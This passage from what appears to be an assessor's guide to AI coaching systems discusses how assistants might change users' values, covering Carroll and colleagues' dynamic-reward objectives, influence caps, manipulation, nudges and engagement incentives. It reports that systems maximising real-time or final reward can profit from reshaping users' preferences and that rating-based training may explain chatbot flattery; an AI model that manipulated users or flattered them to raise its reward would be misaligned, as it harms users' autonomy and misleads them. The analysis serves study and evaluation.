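Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used this idea against a test Sunstein had earlier proposed with the economist Richard Thaler. The test concerns nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. Under the test, a nudge is legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given full information, time to reflect and no irrational thinking. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) illustrates the objection with a man deciding whether to adopt a child. He now values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but if he adopts, he will value a child-free life at 4 and parenthood at 128. If the government nudges him into adopting, the nudge passes the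 test easily, but only because adopting changed his values.

Asking users whether they approve of a change before it as well as after, as in Ana's endorsement record, rules out the nudge, because the would-be parent says no beforehand. But in Pettigrew's second case, sincere approval at both times is still not enough. This person values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If he adopts, those values fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, yet adopting takes him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12. Ana would be in a similar position if she longed to be a perfectionist, became one, and still preferred it to being careless, but now enjoyed very little. The record should therefore cover how well her life is going overall, as well as whether she would choose the change again.

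### Weighting past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a group of selves at different times. Whoever decides now decides for the whole group, much as a government decides for citizens who disagree, so the decision should rest on a weighted average of what the different selves value. For Ana, with a weight *w* on her later self, the score of an option is

*G* = (1 − *w*) × earlier score + *w* × later score

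Every past, present or future self gets some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent. A past self that made sacrifices for the present one may be owed more, and so may future selves whom the decision affects heavily. Within these limits people can choose the weights, and many give less to a future self they barely recognise as themselves.

Pettigrew then applies the before-and-after test to the weighted scores. In his examples, the present self counts three times as much as the future one. If Ana uses the same weights, *w* is 1/4 in January. If she still favours her present self three to one in December, *w* rises to 3/4.

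| What Ana gets | *w* = 1/4 (January) | *w* = 1/2 | *w* = 3/4 (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain coaching | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Engineered love of check-ins | 4.75 | 6.5 | 8.25 |
| Hard change she asked for | 5.25 | 6.5 | 7.75 |

Compared with no help, the hard change passes at both times and the check-in option fails in January. Most people would want this verdict, but it holds only for a narrow range of weights. The hard change beats no help once *w* exceeds 0.2, and the check-in option does so once *w* exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. If Ana gave her later self a weight of 0.3 in January, both would pass, and at 0.15 neither would. The two tie at equal weights, and no value of *w* makes the hard change the best of the four options.

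An operator would also struggle to find out what Ana's weights are. Pettigrew suggests looking at what people say about their future selves, at their past choices, and at what similar people do. Often the person has not set any weights, because she has never thought about it. In that case, he would allow a nudge only on strong evidence that she would set weights that favour it. He objects to letting governments choose the ends instead, and thinks the objection may extend to any actor with great power over someone's life. Ana's employer seems to be such an actor, because it decides her promotions.

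Adding up the scores of different selves also assumes that a 7 in January means the same as a 7 in December. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that philosophers and economists dispute this. They add that selves could vote strategically. If January Ana knew that somebody would add her score to December Ana's, she could protect herself by scoring the check-in option at minus 1,000, and December Ana could exaggerate her own score in response.

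### A model in which actions change the reward

Carroll and colleagues asked what an AI system will do if it optimises for preferences it can change. Designers usually describe such a system with a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the world's state *s* and takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward. It looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function stays the same throughout.

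In the new model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the reward depends on the person's cognitive state *θ*, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions affect *θ* as well as the world:

(*s*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁) ~ T( · | *s*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

reward for the step, as judged from *θ* = *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

The *θ* in the second line can differ from the one the person has at that step. She can judge today's events by the values she had last year, or by values she might have had. Designers therefore have to choose which values to judge each step by, and ordinary methods make that choice implicitly. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every set of values the person could come to hold.

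In one of their examples, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to work out. A nudge makes her energised. If the trainer does nothing, she stays tired, or becomes tired again if she was energised. When tired, Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

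Suppose the trainer maximises the sum of Diana's scores at each moment. Over two steps, leaving her alone gives a total of 10 + 10 = 20 and nudging gives −100 + 100 = 0, so the trainer leaves her alone. Over three steps, leaving her alone gives 30 and nudging gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it nudges. Diana objects just as strongly in both cases, but the trainer overrides her in the longer one because the high scores after the change have time to outweigh the initial −100.

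Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, shown here with what each would have the trainer do when Diana starts out tired.

| Objective | Whose values judge each step | Result for Diana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she holds at that step | Nudge, from three steps on | Rewards changing her into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | Those she holds at the end | Nudge | Ignores every earlier objection |
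| Initial reward | Those she holds at the start | Leave alone | Can lock her into them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Leave alone | Gives up on helping her improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds at that step, which must develop as they would without the system | Leave alone | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Misses long-term costs and benefits |
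| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to hold | Leave alone | Often allows only inaction |

Two of these roughly resemble common training methods. Training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is close to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. That would help explain why chatbots flatter. In Ana's table, the engineered love of check-ins scores highest under final reward.

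Judging a system by the user's initial values seems safer, since the system then gains nothing by making the user easier to please. But a therapy chatbot that learned what its user, Charlie, wanted while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought would go on encouraging them, even if he would later have come to question them. Initial values can also lead a system to change someone for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves that ambition pushes him to live as a poet, and keeps pushing after he finds that he hates it.

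Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how a personal assistant could lock in old values even while it keeps learning. *V* stands for the user's values and *M* for the assistant's picture of them:

*M*(*t*+1) = (1 − *λ*) *M*(*t*) + *λ* *V*(*t*)

change in *V* due to the assistant = *α* (*M*(*t*) − *V*(*t*))

Here *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its estimate of the user's values, and *α* is how strongly it influences her. Suppose the importance Ana attaches to productivity falls from 8 to 4. If *λ* is 0.1, the coach's estimate drops only to 7.6 at the next update, and until it catches up, the coach pulls her back towards her earlier values. Tomašev and colleagues assume these equations and simulate their consequences, so they have not shown that real assistants do this. But their model does show that an assistant that sticks to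 a user's earlier values is influencing her.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help either. A system that looks only one step ahead can't carry out a slow plan to alter someone's tastes, but it will serve clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Planning further ahead lets the system account for that loss, but it also makes slow changes to the user more rewarding. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of values and can't return to the first after changing. In these cases, a system maximising real-time reward over a long enough period will change the person's values whenever her average score afterwards would be clearly higher than the best it could get by leaving them alone. Ana's check-in option fits this description, so the coach would choose it despite her early irritation, because years of tens would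 follow.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal and the careful version of "better by both". A policy π qualifies if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every *θ* the person could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged from *θ*. Among the policies that qualify, the system must choose one that cannot be improved for one set of values without making things worse for another. Inaction always qualifies, and for Diana nothing else does.

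The full version is stricter than the table of Ana's scores suggests, because it counts every set of values that some policy could produce. That includes the values Ana would have if the coach manipulated her into loving check-ins. If she would then hate plain coaching more than no help, plain coaching fails, even though nobody intends to manipulate her that way. Carroll and colleagues accept that their proposal is very conservative, and say that if no action passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. That advice goes too far for coaching, since people often hire a coach to become someone their present self would find uncomfortable.

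### Changes that differ only in process

In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would want more of them. His case has the same states, actions, transitions and scores as Diana's. Yet most people feel sure that the system should leave Bob alone, and many would be glad if the trainer got Diana off the couch. Any objective that looks only at the numbers has to treat the two alike, so it will go wrong with one of them. (Carroll and colleagues are themselves unsure about Diana, who may have every right to be left on her couch.)

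The check-in option and the hard change both score worse than no help by Ana's earlier values and much better by her later ones. The hard change seems acceptable because Ana asked for it, knew what the coach would do and could have stopped it. The check-in option seems wrong because the operator chose it for her. The one-point differences in their scores, between 3 and 4 and between 10 and 9, don't explain these judgments, and swapping the scores wouldn't change anyone's mind.

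Her scores leave this out because they record how much she would like each year, while her wish to become a different kind of person is a meta-preference. Someone with what Callard calls a proleptic reason will often score the goal low at first because she can't yet see much of its value. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express meta-preferences, and suggest letting people score the transition from one set of values to another. Such scores would distinguish Ana's two options, but the operator could get them only by asking her.

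In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that an assistant should aim to meet the standards that suit its role, as agreed by the people with a stake in it, rather than to satisfy preferences. A good human coach keeps to what she and her client agreed, says so when she thinks the goal is a mistake, and doesn't make the client dependent on her. She doesn't calculate a weighted average of the client's earlier and later values. This approach avoids choosing between January Ana and May Ana, but the employer is also a stakeholder and would have views about the standards.

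It helps an assessor to separate two decisions that the phrase "whose values count" covers. The first is what should happen to Ana now. Her present values should usually decide that, once she has seen her earlier answers and had a break from the coach. If she still wants planned Saturdays, nobody should take them away to satisfy values she no longer holds. The second is whether the coach was entitled to bring the change about, which depends on what she agreed to beforehand. Ana had refused permission, and her later approval can't supply it, so the auditor should record the change as one the operator had no right to cause, even if she keeps her planned Saturdays.

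### Capping how far a system may move someone

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit that doesn't require anyone to decide which self is right. They compare the path a person's preferences take with the system, under policy π, with the path they would take under a baseline policy π₀. The divergence at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = *d*( E_π[*θ*ₜ], E_π₀[*θ*ₜ] )

where E is the expected preference state and *d* is some measure of distance. The system must then satisfy two conditions:

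- Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*
- Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ*_max at every *t*

*B* limits total influence. Kanwal and Tran intend *δ*_max to limit how fast preferences shift, but as written it limits how far they may be from the baseline at any one time. Suppose Ana's liking for planning would stay at 4 out of 10 without the coach. A *δ*_max of 2 allows the coach to raise it to 6 overnight. Limiting the speed would require a cap on how much Δ grows from one month to the next.

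The total also depends on when a change happens. If Ana's liking for planning rises to 6 in February and stays there, the gap of 2 counts eleven times by December and uses up 22 units of budget. The same lasting change in November uses up only 4, so a coach with a yearly budget would do best to make its changes late in the year. The formula also compares averages. A coach equally likely to make Ana love planning or loathe it could leave her expected preference at the baseline, and its measured influence would then be zero. An operator who adopts the idea should therefore track individual users and check the size of lasting changes separately from their timing.

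The choice of baseline matters even more. Kanwal and Tran mention minimal intervention as one possibility and, in education, what a human tutor would have done. If the baseline is no help, both the hard change and the love of check-ins use a lot of budget. If it is a good human coach, the hard change uses little, because such a coach would also have helped Ana learn to say no, while the love of check-ins still counts in full. This gives the right answer, but only because someone has already decided what a good coach does. For some users the no-help baseline is plainly wrong, and Kanwal and Tran concede that it is insufficient in cases such as addiction. If a man would drink more each month without help, a system that gets him sober moves him far from that baseline.

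Measuring the divergence is also hard. Nobody can observe *θ* directly, so the operator must infer it from what Ana does and says. If she plans her Saturdays, she may have come to like planning, or she may only be trying to keep up with a growing workload. Where preferences can't be observed, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people choose in a fixed situation. The operator could offer Ana the same few choices every month, such as whether to fill a free afternoon or leave it open. Her baseline path is even harder to estimate, because she can't spend the same year both with and without the coach. The operator would have to use similar colleagues who start later, but their average may be wrong about her. Kanwal and Tran also don't specify how large the limits should be or how to measure distance, and an operator could choose either one so that almost any system passes.

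Even a rough cap is useful alongside endorsement, because it can flag a change while the user is content. A monthly choice about free afternoons might have shown the shift in Ana's Saturdays before she noticed it or came to approve of it. But the cap can't distinguish a change she wants from one she doesn't, so a single limit for all her preferences would either block the hard change or allow the love of check-ins.

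The operator can avoid this problem by basing the limits on Ana's January form. She asked for help with turning people down, so the limits can allow a large change in her wish to be liked. She listed her weekends as off limits, so even a small change there should pause the coaching until someone has talked to her. She never mentioned wanting to enjoy the check-ins, so a sharp rise in her enjoyment of them should also prompt a review. These limits let the operator treat the two changes differently despite their similar scores. But the coach could stay within every limit and still teach Ana to refuse her colleagues by making her ashamed of having been so obliging.

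## Judging the techniques used to change the user

If the coach shamed Ana into refusing her colleagues, it would produce a change she had asked for by a method she never agreed to. One product can mix good techniques with bad ones, so an assessor has to look at each technique separately.

### The techniques and how they work

Chatbots built for health research mostly rely on a few familiar methods. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbots for Promoting Health Behavioral Changes* reviewed 15 studies, nine of which drew on theories of behaviour change. In practice, this meant setting goals, tracking behaviour and reinforcing it. Commercial products often add game features and a friendly personality. The example coach might use these techniques as follows.

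| Technique | What Ana sees | How it works on her |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | A note at three o'clock that she owes a colleague some figures | Brings back an intention she has already formed |
| Self-monitoring | A weekly count of promises kept | Shows her how she is doing, which encourages her to continue |
| Plan | "When I shut my laptop, I write tomorrow's list" | Ties an action to a cue, so she needn't decide each time |
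| Streak | "41 days in a row" | Gives her something to lose if she misses a day |
| Reward | A badge after ten planned days | Attaches something pleasant to the behaviour |
| Tailored persuasion | A message worded and timed for her | Uses data on what has moved her, or people like her, before |
| Simulated warmth | "I'm proud of you" | Draws on the feelings she has towards people who care about her |

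Reminders and plans help Ana do what she has already decided to do. Streaks and badges give her an extra reason to plan, unrelated to keeping her promises to colleagues. Tailoring can strengthen any of the other techniques, because a coach can use the same data to work out when a suggestion would be useful and when she is least able to resist one.

The same technique can help one person and harm another. In *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, Jacobs (2019) imagines a woman with exercise bulimia who uses the calorie counter MyFitnessPal. Badges and comparisons with other users may help most people stick to a diet, but they could push her to eat even less. Jacobs also quotes a person with an eating disorder who said that seeing her progress in an app made her want to fast more. An operator therefore can't rely on a list of approved techniques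 without also considering who will use the app.

### Hidden and open manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was influencing her. Persuasion offers her reasons and coercion takes away her options, but in both cases she usually knows what is happening. Someone who discovers she has been manipulated feels played, because she didn't understand her own motives at the time.

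The weakness may be common, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or particular to one person. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt stressed, defeated or useless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at them. An AI coach has less need to infer such feelings, because users tell it about them. Ana might mention in March that she is dreading her next review, and the coach could use this to help her prepare or to frighten her into planning more.

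Many tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative are not hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists guilt trips, nagging and sulking among them, and their targets can hardly fail to notice. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk uses such cases to argue that manipulation need not be covert. In one, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, someone competing for a promotion drinks in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, offers her drinks, and is open about wanting her to relapse.

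Susser and colleagues suspect that in cases like these the manipulator has tried to hide the strategy and failed. They argue that once a person knows someone is trying to influence her, she can take this into account as she would any other influence. That may be true of the daughter, but it doesn't fit the alcoholic. Her competitor hides nothing, and her craving persists even though she knows what he is doing.

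Klenk acknowledges that dropping the requirement of secrecy creates a problem. If the target can see the influence and willingly goes along with it, it is hard to explain what is wrong. If she goes along unwillingly, the case starts to look like coercion. His solution is to ask why the manipulator chose that method. In his view, manipulators choose whatever works, and the aim of showing the other person good reasons plays no part in the choice. He first called this carelessness but now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the earlier word made people think of lazy manipulators rather than scheming ones.

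This view is a problem for any operator that chooses messages by experiment. Suppose the example coach tries twenty wordings and keeps the one that brings most users back. The winning message may contain a good reason, but only by luck, because the experiment didn't select for one. The operator could largely avoid the problem by testing only messages that give a true and relevant reason, and keeping the one that users find most helpful.

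An assessor can judge a technique without settling what "manipulation" means. Concealment and exploitation are both faults, and a coach can commit either without the other. For example, a coach that openly shames Ana exploits her without concealing anything.

### Nudges and boosts

Nudges steer a person's choices, whereas boosts build skills that she can use elsewhere. The example coach would nudge Ana if it showed "Plan my day" as a large green button and "Not today" in small grey letters. It would boost her if it taught her to estimate how long a task will take by looking up how long the last similar one took. Ana could still make these estimates after she stopped using the coach, but the button would no longer affect her choices.

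Susser and colleagues think only some nudges are manipulative. In their view, nutrition labels aren't, because they encourage people to stop and think. Placing the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it works outside people's awareness and uses a bias. Susser and colleagues add that enough benefit could still justify it.

The operator of an AI coach is responsible for choosing a screen layout that makes "Not today" hard to find, even though the screen has to have some layout. Defenders of nudging point out that some food in a cafeteria has to be at eye level, so the cafeteria influences people whatever it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

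Even a nudge that only informs people can steer them by which information it includes. Nutrition labels may lead shoppers to think about health rather than taste, and a weekly chart of completed tasks may lead Ana to value finishing many small tasks over one large one.

Boosts are more respectful in one way, because they leave the user better able to manage alone. But learning takes effort, and not everyone wants to learn. When Ana stopped using the coach, she asked for the reminders back. She knows how they work and would rather not train her memory, so the operator has no reason to insist.

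### Pressure from outside and support she asked for

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory classifies motivation by how far a person experiences it as her own. With intrinsic motivation, she does something because she enjoys it. With integrated motivation, she does it because she has come to see its value and has made that value part of how she lives, even if she doesn't enjoy it. With external regulation, she does it for a reward or to avoid a punishment. The theory predicts that people try harder and persist longer when the motivation is their own.

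In *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies*, Alberts uses the theory to criticise habit apps. Streaks, badges and leader boards regulate people from outside, so people who abandon the app, often within weeks, tend to abandon the new behaviour too. Some notifications go further and call inactive users lazy, or come from a virtual character who acts hurt. Making the app more fun doesn't solve the problem, because it motivates people to use the app rather than to do what the app is meant to help them do. Of 15 human-computer interaction studies that applied the theory to behaviour change, 11 relied on making the app itself enjoyable.

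She proposes instead that the app teach skills such as monitoring one's own behaviour and rearranging one's surroundings, then gradually do less. She suggests that falling use may be a sign of success, and that subscriptions could include a "graduation" phase. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research, so it supports the general argument better than it supports specific claims about how much harm streaks do.

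In *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing* (2012), Deci and Ryan distinguish autonomy, the opposite of control, from independence, the opposite of dependence. A person can depend on help and still be autonomous if she willingly accepts it. For example, someone who asks a friend to meet her at the gym at seven relies on outside pressure, but she arranged it herself. They say that autonomy, rather than independence, matters for effective change.

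The reply works for a streak that Ana requests because she knows a visible count keeps her going. It doesn't work for an operator who turns streaks on for everybody and cites the lack of complaints. It also doesn't answer the practical part of Alberts's criticism, since even a streak Ana chose may leave her with nothing to keep her going when the count stops. Before turning it on, the coach should ask whether she wants to be able to manage without it eventually.

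### Drawing out the user's own reasons

Counsellors who use motivational interviewing to draw out a client's reasons for change should not give directions or present themselves as experts, according to *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025), which presents a chatbot for smokers called MIBot. The counsellors ask about the client's behaviour, connect it to what she values and listen for change talk and sustain talk. Change talk is anything that shows she is considering or planning a change, such as Ana saying that she would sleep better without worrying about what she has forgotten. Sustain talk gives reasons why change would be hard, such as "Fridays are hopeless", or states that the habit will continue. A session has gone well if it produces more change talk than sustain talk.

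Change talk needs care as a measure of success once a chatbot is rewarded for it. The chatbot could ask Ana only what she would gain by planning her Fridays and never what she would lose. All the reasons in the transcript would be hers, but the chatbot would have chosen which ones she heard herself say. An assessor should check whether the coach also asks about the drawbacks of changing and whether the user's answers affect what it does next.

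The evidence that motivational interviewing explains the results of chatbots is weaker than its reputation among human counsellors might suggest. In *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?*, participants became more motivated to quit whichever version of the chatbot they talked to, so the rise can't be attributed to motivational interviewing. The researchers don't know which features made the difference, and they suggest that a more confrontational chatbot would make a clearer comparison. Just talking about smoking may help. But the case for a respectful style doesn't depend on its being more effective, and nothing in this result suggests that an operator would lose much by adopting it.

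Erkan Basar has tried to build this respect into chatbots for smoking and sexual health. In *Autonomy-supporting chatbots* (2026), Basar, Balaji and colleagues aim for "volitional" behaviour change, meaning change that comes from the person's own will. The abstract of Basar's Radboud University dissertation, *Responsible and Healthy Conversations with Engaging Chatbots* (2025), describes combining a language model with structured counselling strategies. The model makes conversations less repetitive, which keeps people from giving up early, while the structure limits what the model can do in them. Basar also found that such chatbots still need human oversight.

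In Radboud University's *How a chatbot can give (ethical) advice on how to quit smoking*, Basar recommends against using general chatbots for health behaviour. One of his reasons is that they merely calculate the most probable next word, which describes current systems poorly because developers also train them on people's ratings and other signals. His better reason is that companies design general chatbots to keep people engaged, and an engaging conversation may not be good counselling. His own chatbots also have to be engaging, since a smoker who stops talking to one gets no help from it, so their structure has to ensure that engagement supports the smoker's attempt to quit.

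### Users who stop checking the advice

A technique can be honest and still weaken a user's control over her life. One analysis of health apps breaks autonomy into three requirements:

- Independence: the user herself decides which of her wishes to act on.
- Authenticity: those wishes are truly her own.
- Options: she has an adequate range of things to choose from.

The analysis covers all three when someone installs an app, starts using it and continues to use it, because the app learns more about her over time. In its example, Ella often sits on the couch after work feeling guilty about not exercising. Her app has learned this, and one evening it sends her advice about yoga with a discount on a yoga magazine. She subscribes. If guilt produced her wish for the magazine, the wish may not be authentic. She may also have read the offer as health advice and never considered it as a purchase,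 which would undermine her independence. And the offer may have kept her from thinking of options she would have preferred, such as a free class.

The researchers behind this analysis also surveyed 1,029 people, a representative sample of Dutch mobile users, and published the results in 2018. Only 29.0% agreed that app developers' main interest was improving users' health, while 42.7% disagreed. People who used health apps were more trusting than people who didn't:

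| | Users of health apps | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that developers mainly want to improve users' health | 38.1% | 26.7% |
| Perceived intent to manipulate (1–7) | 3.61 | 4.30 |
| Believe personalised advertisements can influence their own behaviour better than generic ones | 43.9% | 35.5% |

Users were less suspicious of the apps, although more of them thought that personalised messages would work on them. This may be because trusting people are more likely to install health apps, or because using the apps makes people more trusting, and a single survey can't show which. The survey also measured attitudes, mainly to advertising, rather than autonomy itself.

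If use does make people more trusting, that raises a concern close to the one in *Autonomy-Respectful E-Coaching Systems* (Kamphorst, 2020). Kamphorst notes that an e-coach suggests things its users have not seen before, so they have no settled view about them, and that its methods of persuasion may change over time and between situations. Users who have had good advice for months may stop checking whether each new suggestion fits their own goals, plans and values. Kamphorst holds that those goals and plans make up the standpoint from which a person runs her life, and that it erodes if she stops making the effort to consult it. She would then be determining less of her own course, even if the coach never gave a bad suggestion.

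People often hire coaches to do some of their thinking, and a runner who follows her trainer's schedule without questioning every session hasn't lost control of her life. The comparison is limited, though, because the runner knows her trainer's methods and would probably notice if they changed. Ana might not notice that her coach had moved from giving reasons to praising her, or that its suggestions had spread from her work to her weekends. Kamphorst argues philosophically and doesn't estimate how many users become complacent, but operators could measure this.

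He ends with design recommendations against complacency. His argument suggests that such measures have to make the user consult her own goals when it matters. The coach could ask Ana how a new routine would fit into her week before recommending it, or offer two routines with different drawbacks so that she has to choose. It should also tell her when its methods change. These steps would be maddening with every reminder, so the operator should save them for new routines and for suggestions that affect a new part of her life.

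With users' permission, an operator could also test for complacency directly by occasionally making a suggestion that conflicts with what they wrote on their first form, then counting how many object. If Ana accepted a proposal to plan her Sundays, the coach would remind her that she had wanted her weekends left alone. A high acceptance rate for ordinary suggestions would be weak evidence of complacency, because the suggestions may be good.

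### A coach that learns which message works

*Psychology-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situated Virtual Coaching in Smoking Cessation* (Albers, 2025) describes a virtual coach that learned from results how to tailor its persuasion. In the first study, 671 daily smokers talked to the coach in up to five sessions over about two weeks. At each session, it asked about their current state, for example how motivated they were, and proposed an activity to prepare for quitting, such as finding a picture of the person they wanted to become. It then chose a strategy for motivating them to do the activity. From data on how people responded, the algorithm learned which strategies worked best for someone in a given state, and which state each strategy was likely to leave that person in.

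Albers divided the smokers into four groups, each with a different version of the algorithm. The more complex versions considered people's current states, then also their future states, and finally their similarity to other participants. Across 2,366 interactions, she found some evidence that the added components made the sessions more motivating and, after some time, increased the effort people put into their activities. The version that used current and future states but not similarity seemed to work best.

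The coach's lessons were also fairly specific to the type of activity. Half the activities concerned physical exercise as a way to make quitting easier, and the best strategies for these overlapped little with the best ones for quitting itself. People's current states predicted their effort better than their personality and other fixed characteristics did. An operator may therefore tailor its messages better by asking Ana how she feels today than by building a permanent profile of her, and asking is also less intrusive.

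These results are about effort, and a smoker can work hard at preparatory activities without giving up cigarettes. They also don't show why people tried harder. An algorithm that selects strategies by how much they increase effort is indifferent in Klenk's sense, so whether its messages are legitimate depends on which strategies the designers let it choose from.

In a second study, with 542 smokers, Albers dealt with disagreement between smokers and experts about what helps people quit. Experts think exercise can help, but smokers don't always agree and may skip activities they consider useless. She built a model that weighs both views and can propose activities meant to convince smokers that a particular skill is useful. In simulations, five sessions of its proposals were enough for smokers to build 91% of the skills that experts considered important. The activities meant to change beliefs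 had only small effects. Trying to change a user's belief about what will help her is legitimate if the coach gives her the evidence and leaves her free to disagree, but not if it keeps trying until she gives in.

The third study's ethical analysis concerns fairness. Psychology students wrote feedback messages to some of 679 smokers and vapers, and Albers simulated different ways of sharing out this scarce human help. Giving it to those who would benefit most favoured people who wanted feedback and were already doing well. People who were doing badly tended not to want it and gained less from it, so giving them more of it meant respecting people's wishes less and achieving a smaller total benefit. No algorithm can avoid that choice, and an operator that offers human support should be able to explain which principle it follows.

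### A test for any technique

An assessor can put four questions to every technique a coach uses:

1. Would it still work if someone explained it to the user?
2. Does it build her judgement or replace it?
3. Does it target a weakness?
4. Can she switch it off?

The first question detects hidden manipulation. The operator writes one honest sentence about how the technique works and shows it to a sample of users. If the technique stops working on them, it depended on their ignorance, and the operator should drop it. A slightly weaker effect is acceptable, since people may reasonably respond less to a technique they understand.

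A reminder easily passes the second question because it replaces memory rather than judgement. A technique that replaces judgement may still be acceptable if Ana has given narrow, time-limited consent to it.

The third question is necessary because openness and a shared goal are not enough. Jacobs allows persuasion that plays on emotions or uses peer pressure if it doesn't block or burden the user's options, the user knows about it and how it works, and it serves her own goals. Openly shaming Ana into refusing colleagues could meet all three conditions. Exploiting a weakness therefore requires specific permission, which Ana has given for reminders but not for shame.

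Jacobs proposes that users consent separately to the goal, the persuasive techniques, the kinds of messages and the use of their data, answering "yes", "no" or "more info" to each. They could change their answers at any time, which would let them switch a technique off. She also points out that users may face consequences if they stop using a tool. An employee might have to repay her employer for it, or someone recovering from burnout might need it for her return to work. An off switch in the settings doesn't help much in such cases.

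An app that was honest about its streak would say, "We show you this number because people dislike breaking a run." Most users already know this and the streak still works on them, so it passes the first question. It does less well on judgement, because on a day with nothing to plan, Ana may write a pointless list to keep the number going. It also targets a weakness, the tendency to mind a loss more than an equal gain. If she switches the streak off, she may lose the whole count, so it gets harder to leave the longer she stays.

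So Ana should choose whether to have a streak, and it should have an end date. It should count days on which she planned rather than days on which she opened the coach, and she should be able to pause it without losing her record. It also has to leave out weekends, because a streak that runs seven days a week would penalise her for every unplanned Saturday, even though she had put her Saturdays off limits.

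Suppose Ana doesn't open the coach for three days and receives a message that says "I missed you". If the app told her that everyone gets this message after three days because it brings people back, the message would lose much of its force, since she could no longer take it as a sign that someone had noticed her absence. It gives her no reason to return that relates to her goal. It works through guilt at letting someone down and, if she is lonely, through loneliness, which can contribute to emotional dependence. She could probably turn it off, but in many apps she would also lose her useful reminders.

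Some users know that a script produces such messages and enjoy them, as people enjoy a character in a novel. An operator can let them choose a warm personality for conversations they start themselves. Using that warmth to call back someone who has stayed away is different, because they may have stayed away on purpose. The coach could instead write, "You last used the coach on Tuesday. Do you want to carry on, change the plan or stop?" Fewer people would probably come back, and the example coach's operator would lose a month's fee for each user who stayed away all month.

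## How the operator's goals come to replace the user's

That fee gives the example coach's operator a reason to keep sending "I missed you", whether or not the message makes anyone more organised. Goal substitution happens when developers gradually come to optimise a system for the operator's or payer's goal instead of the user's. This can happen without anyone deciding to put the user second. A team picks a number to stand in for her goal and works to improve it, but over time the number can rise without bringing her closer to that goal. The number may come from the operator's revenue, the ratings used to train the model, the payer, or a score that the user adopts as her own aim.

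### Operators earn from use

A health app can charge for installation, sell subscriptions or extra features, carry advertising, or sell user data. Sax (2021) argues in *Optimization of What?* that all these business models give the operator an incentive to have as many active users as possible. People who keep opening an app see more advertisements, produce more data and are more likely to buy something. Operators therefore try to raise engagement (how much and how long people use a system), which they measure by opens, minutes, streaks or retention. Google's analytics tools can track 500 kinds of event inside an app, so an operator can experiment continuously to find out what brings people back.

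Games work the same way, but a health app's operator can describe the extra use as good for the user. MyFitnessPal presented itself as a calorie counter, yet Sax found that a blog took up around 80% of its home screen. Some posts were advertisements for headphones, sleep products and skincare, written as advice on healthy living. Sax accepts that some people get healthier by using such apps, but he objects that their health is a by-product, because the operator optimises for something else.

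The claim about all business models is a little too strong. An operator that charges once has already been paid, so further use helps it only through recommendations and later sales. The most profitable annual subscriber may be one who pays and never opens the app. A fee per active user, like the example coach's, fits Sax's argument much better. An assessor should read the contract before deciding which incentive the operator has.

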